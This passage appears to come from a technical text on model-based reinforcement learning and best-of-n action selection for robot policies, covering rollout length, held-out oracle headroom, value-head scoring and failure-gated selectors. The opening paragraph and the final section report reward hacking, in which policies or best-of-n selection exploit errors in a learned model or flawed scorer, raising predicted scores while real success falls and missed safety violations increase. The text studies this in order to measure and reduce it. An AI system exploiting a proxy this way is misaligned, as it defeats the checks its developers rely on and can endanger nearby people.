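This result depends on each stop leading to new measurements. If a policy has gone past the turning point by exploiting an error in the models, its next real run collects data in the region where they are wrong. A trainer who has to use the final policy without another round gets no such correction. The ensemble test also evaluates the policy in the same models it trains in, so it is not a held-out check, and those models can share errors.

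### Shorter simulated runs

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) limits the length of each simulated run instead. A dynamics model starts each prediction from its previous one, so errors build up. If the model misplaces the robot by 1 mm at every step and any existing error grows by 10% per step, the total error after k steps is (1.1ᵏ − 1)/0.1 mm, which is 1 mm after one step, 16 mm after ten and 1,164 mm after fifty. The predicted states also become less like the training data, so the error added at each step probably grows too.

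Janner and colleagues start each simulated run from a state that the robot has really visited and stop it after k steps. They also bound how far the resulting estimate of total reward can exceed the truth. Let ε be the model's error per step under the current policy, and let δ be how far that policy has moved from the one that collected the data. Both are measured as the largest difference in the probability of any event. If γ is the discount factor and r the largest possible reward, their bound simplifies to

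2r · ( γᵏδ/(1−γ)² + kε/(1−γ) )

As k grows, the δ term shrinks because a longer simulated run includes more of the current policy's behaviour, but the ε term grows because the model makes more predictions. Adding a step to a run of k steps lowers the bound if γᵏδ is greater than ε. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.10, the best length is 69 steps if ε is 0.05 and 11 steps if ε is 0.09. If ε is 0.10 or more, the best length is zero, which means not using the model.

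A trainer normally knows the model's error only on data from the old policy. Janner and colleagues first added 2δ to that error to allow for the worst case when the policy changes. The total, ε, is then larger than δ, so the best rollout length is always zero. They therefore measured how the error actually grew as the policy changed. It grew more slowly when the model had more training data, which justified some use of the model.

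In practice they chose k by experiment. On a one-legged hopping robot with tasks of 1,000 steps, the best schedule started at one step and rose to 15 during training. Leaving k at 1 throughout kept much of the benefit, 200 steps did worse than shorter runs, and 500 steps were too inaccurate for the policy to learn well. With short runs, the predicted total reward tended to be lower than the real one, so there was no sign that the policy was exploiting the model.

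Much like a KL budget, the limit on k keeps the search near real data without checking each prediction, but it may be too tight in some places and too loose in others. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) therefore adapts the length of simulated runs to where the model seems reliable. But fixed short runs are still standard teaching, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents them as the practical answer to unreliable long runs.

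### Measuring headroom without counting luck

A robot can also use a learned model to choose among actions after training. A *world action model* proposes a short sequence of actions, called a chunk, and predicts what the cameras will see afterwards. Some of these models also have a *value head*, an output that estimates how likely the task is to succeed. The robot can then use best-of-n by sampling several chunks and executing the one with the best predicted result.

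The rules for hyperparameter tuning estimated headroom from a surrogate's uncertainty, but roboticists can measure it by trying every candidate from the same starting state. In *Beyond Visual Quality*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) did this at 48 decisions in simulated kitchen tasks, executing each of 16 candidates once and then letting the policy finish the task. A random candidate succeeded 68.9% of the time, and choosing a successful candidate whenever there was one would have raised this to 79.2%. All the difference came from six decisions, because at each of the other 42 the candidates either all succeeded or all failed. The value head's choices succeeded 66.7% of the time, no better than random choice.

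But the result of a single trial depends on both the candidate's quality and luck in everything the robot does later. Suppose all 16 candidates are equally good and each leads to success half the time. At least one will almost certainly succeed, so this method would show 50 points of headroom when there is none.

Gao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?*, remove the luck by separating the trials used to choose a candidate from the trial used to score it:

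1. Save the exact state of the simulator at a decision.
2. Execute a candidate, let the policy finish the task, and record whether it succeeds.
3. Restore the saved state and repeat with different random seeds, several times for each candidate.
4. Set one continuation aside, and choose the candidate with the most successes in the others.
5. Record how that candidate did in the continuation set aside.
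6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with each continuation set aside in turn, and average the results.

The *held-out oracle* estimates headroom as the average success rate from step 6 minus that of a random candidate. For the 16 equally good candidates, this estimate averages zero, the correct value. In general it tends to be too low, because a few trials don't reliably identify the best candidate. Choosing and scoring on the same trials gives an estimate that is too high on average, so the true headroom lies between the two averages.

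Gao, Cao and colleagues repeated Yuan's measurement on three kitchen tasks and found a similar gain of 12.3 points. With four new continuations for each candidate, the single-trial method gave 10.2 points and the held-out oracle gave 0.9. On a second benchmark, they used 17 continuations to narrow the range for the real headroom. For Cosmos Policy, which Yuan and colleagues had also used, the single-trial method gave 7.9 points, but they estimated the real headroom at about 1.9 to 4.1. Luck therefore accounted for roughly half to three-quarters of the apparent headroom. Before collecting these data, they had predicted that the real share would be clearly below half, and the result did not confirm that.

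The candidates were too similar for the choice between them to matter much. After 16 steps, their gripper positions typically differed by only 1.5 to 3.5 mm. Gao, Cao and colleagues then made more varied candidates by shifting the policy's own chunk in six directions, by up to about 10 cm. With these candidates, the held-out oracle's choices usually beat the policy's own chunk by 4.5 to 16 points, depending on the model and task. However, the candidates with the largest shift were on average 7 to 14 points worse than the policy's chunk, so a poor scorer could make performance much worse.

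### Headroom that a scorer cannot reach

The released benchmark includes a test set of 69 decisions by Cosmos Policy, each with the policy's own chunk and six shifted versions. Here is how different ways of choosing changed the success rate, compared with always using the policy's own chunk:

| Way of choosing | Change in success, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out oracle | +11.2 | 4.7 to 19.8 |
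| Random candidate | −8.1 | −13.6 to −3.3 |
| Value head | −9.6 | −17.5 to −2.2 |

The possible gain from choosing among candidate actions depends only on the candidates, but the gain a proxy can deliver also depends on how well it ranks them. Here the possible gain was about 11 points, but a robot choosing with the value head would have lost nearly 10, so with that scorer it does best to generate only one candidate.

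A developer therefore needs to measure how much results improve when the held-out oracle chooses among the candidate actions, and how much they improve when the scorer chooses. If the oracle's choices barely improve results, a better scorer won't help and the robot needs different candidates. If the oracle's choices improve results a lot but the scorer's don't, the developer should improve the scorer, or use the policy's actions unchanged until the scorer is better.

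The value head failed even though it judged situations well. In tests on the kitchen tasks, a fine-tuned version ranked a state that led to success above one that led to failure about 90% of the time. But within a single decision, its scores were almost unrelated to which candidate would succeed. GPT-5 had the same weakness in Landesberg's study, where its scores differed mostly between prompts. Better predictions would probably not have helped, because the value head did not choose significantly better when it was given the real state after each action.

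The information needed to compare actions was present elsewhere in the network. Gao, Cao and colleagues trained a simple linear model to predict success from the network's internal representation of the predicted future. Across 11 sets of kitchen candidates, the correlation between its predictions and true outcomes within each decision averaged 0.19, which is still weak, compared with 0.01 for the value head. The learned model in *MA-WAM* (2026) also ranked actions better than chance, picking the better of two candidates 58% to 74% of the time over eight steps in simulated multi-agent tasks. However, a higher reward over eight steps does not guarantee success in the end.

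### Deciding first whether to deviate

Gao, Cao and colleagues first built a selector that ranked all the candidates and deviated from the policy's chunk only if another candidate scored higher by some margin. When they chose the margin by cross-validation, the best choice was never to deviate. An average shift does harm, and the ranker was not accurate enough to overcome this. (A later search with stronger regularisation found some settings that seemed to help by up to 2 points.)

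Nearly all of the real room for improvement was in decisions where the policy's own chunk was likely to fail. Gao, Cao and colleagues therefore built their next selector with a *failure gate*, which estimates the probability that the policy's chunk will fail from the network's internal representation of that chunk's predicted result. If the estimate is below a threshold, the robot executes the chunk unchanged. Otherwise, the model predicts the results of 12 shifted versions, and a separate ranker chooses one. They trained the gate and the ranker on true outcomes from 320 starting states and chose the threshold by cross-validation.

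They fixed the selector before testing it on 400 new starting states, with up to three decisions from each. It deviated from the policy's chunk at 45% of the decisions and raised the success rate by 2.0 points per decision (95% interval 0.7 to 3.4). With the same gate but a random shift, success fell by 1.9 points, and always using the shift that had worked best in training gained almost nothing, so both the gate and the choice of shift were necessary. The gate also sometimes deviated where the policy's chunk would have succeeded every time, which lowered success by 7.6 points in those cases.

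The gains were larger over whole tasks, where the robot could deviate at three points:

| Test | Policy alone | With selector |
|---|---|---|
| New episodes of the training tasks | 76.9% | 81.6% |
| Those in which the robot started in an unusual position | 65.1% | 75.8% |
| Those in which objects were in unusual places | 88.6% | 87.4% |
| New tasks, with the robot in an unusual position | 62.6% | 69.8% |

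The selector helped most where the policy was weakest, and may have slightly reduced success where the policy already succeeded nearly 90% of the time. A version also trained on the new tasks reached 76.0% on them, so a little over half of the gain carried over without that training.

The gate is a stopping rule that can skip the search entirely. In cross-validation, searching at every decision gained 0.9 points, while searching at about half of them gained 2.6. However, the learned simulator may contribute less than these results suggest. On the training tasks, a ranker that used only the current scene and the direction of the shift gained 1.9 points, compared with 2.5 for the full version, and the difference was within the margin of error. All of these tests took place in simulation, where researchers can restore a state exactly and collect the branching outcomes that the selector needs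 for training.

### More candidates with a faulty scorer

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens as the number of candidates, N, grows. At each decision, the researchers drew up to 75 candidate chunks from a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. They ran 60 simulated tasks ten times each. The tasks had safety rules, such as not touching a nearby hand.

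The scorer in these experiments was a physics simulator, not a learned model. It predicted the next five control steps and gave equal weight to safety and progress on the task. The researchers introduced one of three errors: random noise with a standard deviation of 10 cm in the predicted positions of objects, a simulated arm that responded too weakly to commands, or one that responded too strongly. They then scored each chosen action again in the accurate simulator to measure how much the flawed one had overstated its score.

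| Scorer | N | Safe completion | Episodes with a violation | Average overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% | – |
| Accurate simulator | 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% | 0 |
| Noisy positions | 75 | 44.5% | 9.8% | 0.170 |
| Arm too weak | 75 | 48.7% | 7.8% | 0.006 |
| Arm too strong | 75 | 47.8% | 9.5% | 0.005 |

The overstatements can't be compared directly between errors, because noise makes all the scores vary much more. Averaged over the three errors, safe completion rose from 43.8% with one candidate to 47.0% with 75, about half the improvement from accurate scoring. Even with the accurate simulator, safe completion had already reached about 50% at N = 5, so drawing more candidates improved completion little, although it may have reduced violations.

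Some individual tasks went much worse. When the task was to place a frying pan and object positions were noisy, raising N from 5 to 75 increased the average predicted score from 0.119 to 0.196, while the accurate score of the same actions fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The robot almost never succeeded, although it reached 100% with accurate scoring. In a group of tasks near people, with an arm that responded too strongly, safe completion fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75. With more repetitions, it fell by a similar amount, from 77% to 64%. The researchers chose these examples after seeing the results. In the group near people, the predicted score also fell, so that case doesn't show the usual pattern, in which the predicted score rises as the accurate score falls.

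A larger N also gave the scorer more chances to miss a danger. On 40 of the tasks, the researchers counted chosen actions that the scorer predicted to be safe but that broke a safety rule in the accurate simulator. Between N = 5 and N = 75, this count rose from 17 to 50 with the weak arm and from 16 to 42 with the strong one. With noisy positions, they considered only candidates predicted to be safe, and the count rose from 95 to 161. Part of that last increase may come from 268 decisions they left out at N = 5 because no candidate looked safe. A filter based on the scorer's predictions cannot remove these actions, because the scorer predicts no violation.

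Soft best-of-n, which sometimes chooses a candidate other than the top-scoring one, helped a little. With the best setting for each error, safe completion at N = 75 rose from 48.7% to 53.0% with the weak arm, from 47.8% to 52.2% with the strong arm, and from 44.5% to 45.8% with noisy positions. These gains are uncertain because even the largest is only about 1.5 standard errors, with 600 episodes behind each figure, and because the researchers picked the best settings after seeing the results.

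Soft selection reduces the influence of any one overestimated score, but it adds no information about which action is better. If noise has scrambled the ranking, softer selection only brings the result closer to that of a random choice, which here is the 43.8% the policy achieves alone. The best amount of softness also depended on the error, so a developer who doesn't know the error can't tell how much to use.

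Changing the weights on safety and progress was no more dependable. The researchers fitted new weights for each error, using accurate scores on saved decisions. With the strong arm, safe completion rose from 52.3% to 53.9%, but with the weak arm it fell from 54.2% to 48.8%. With noisy positions, the fitted weight on safety was zero. Safe completion rose from 45.5% to 47.7%, but so did the share of episodes with a violation, from 8.5% to 9.2%.
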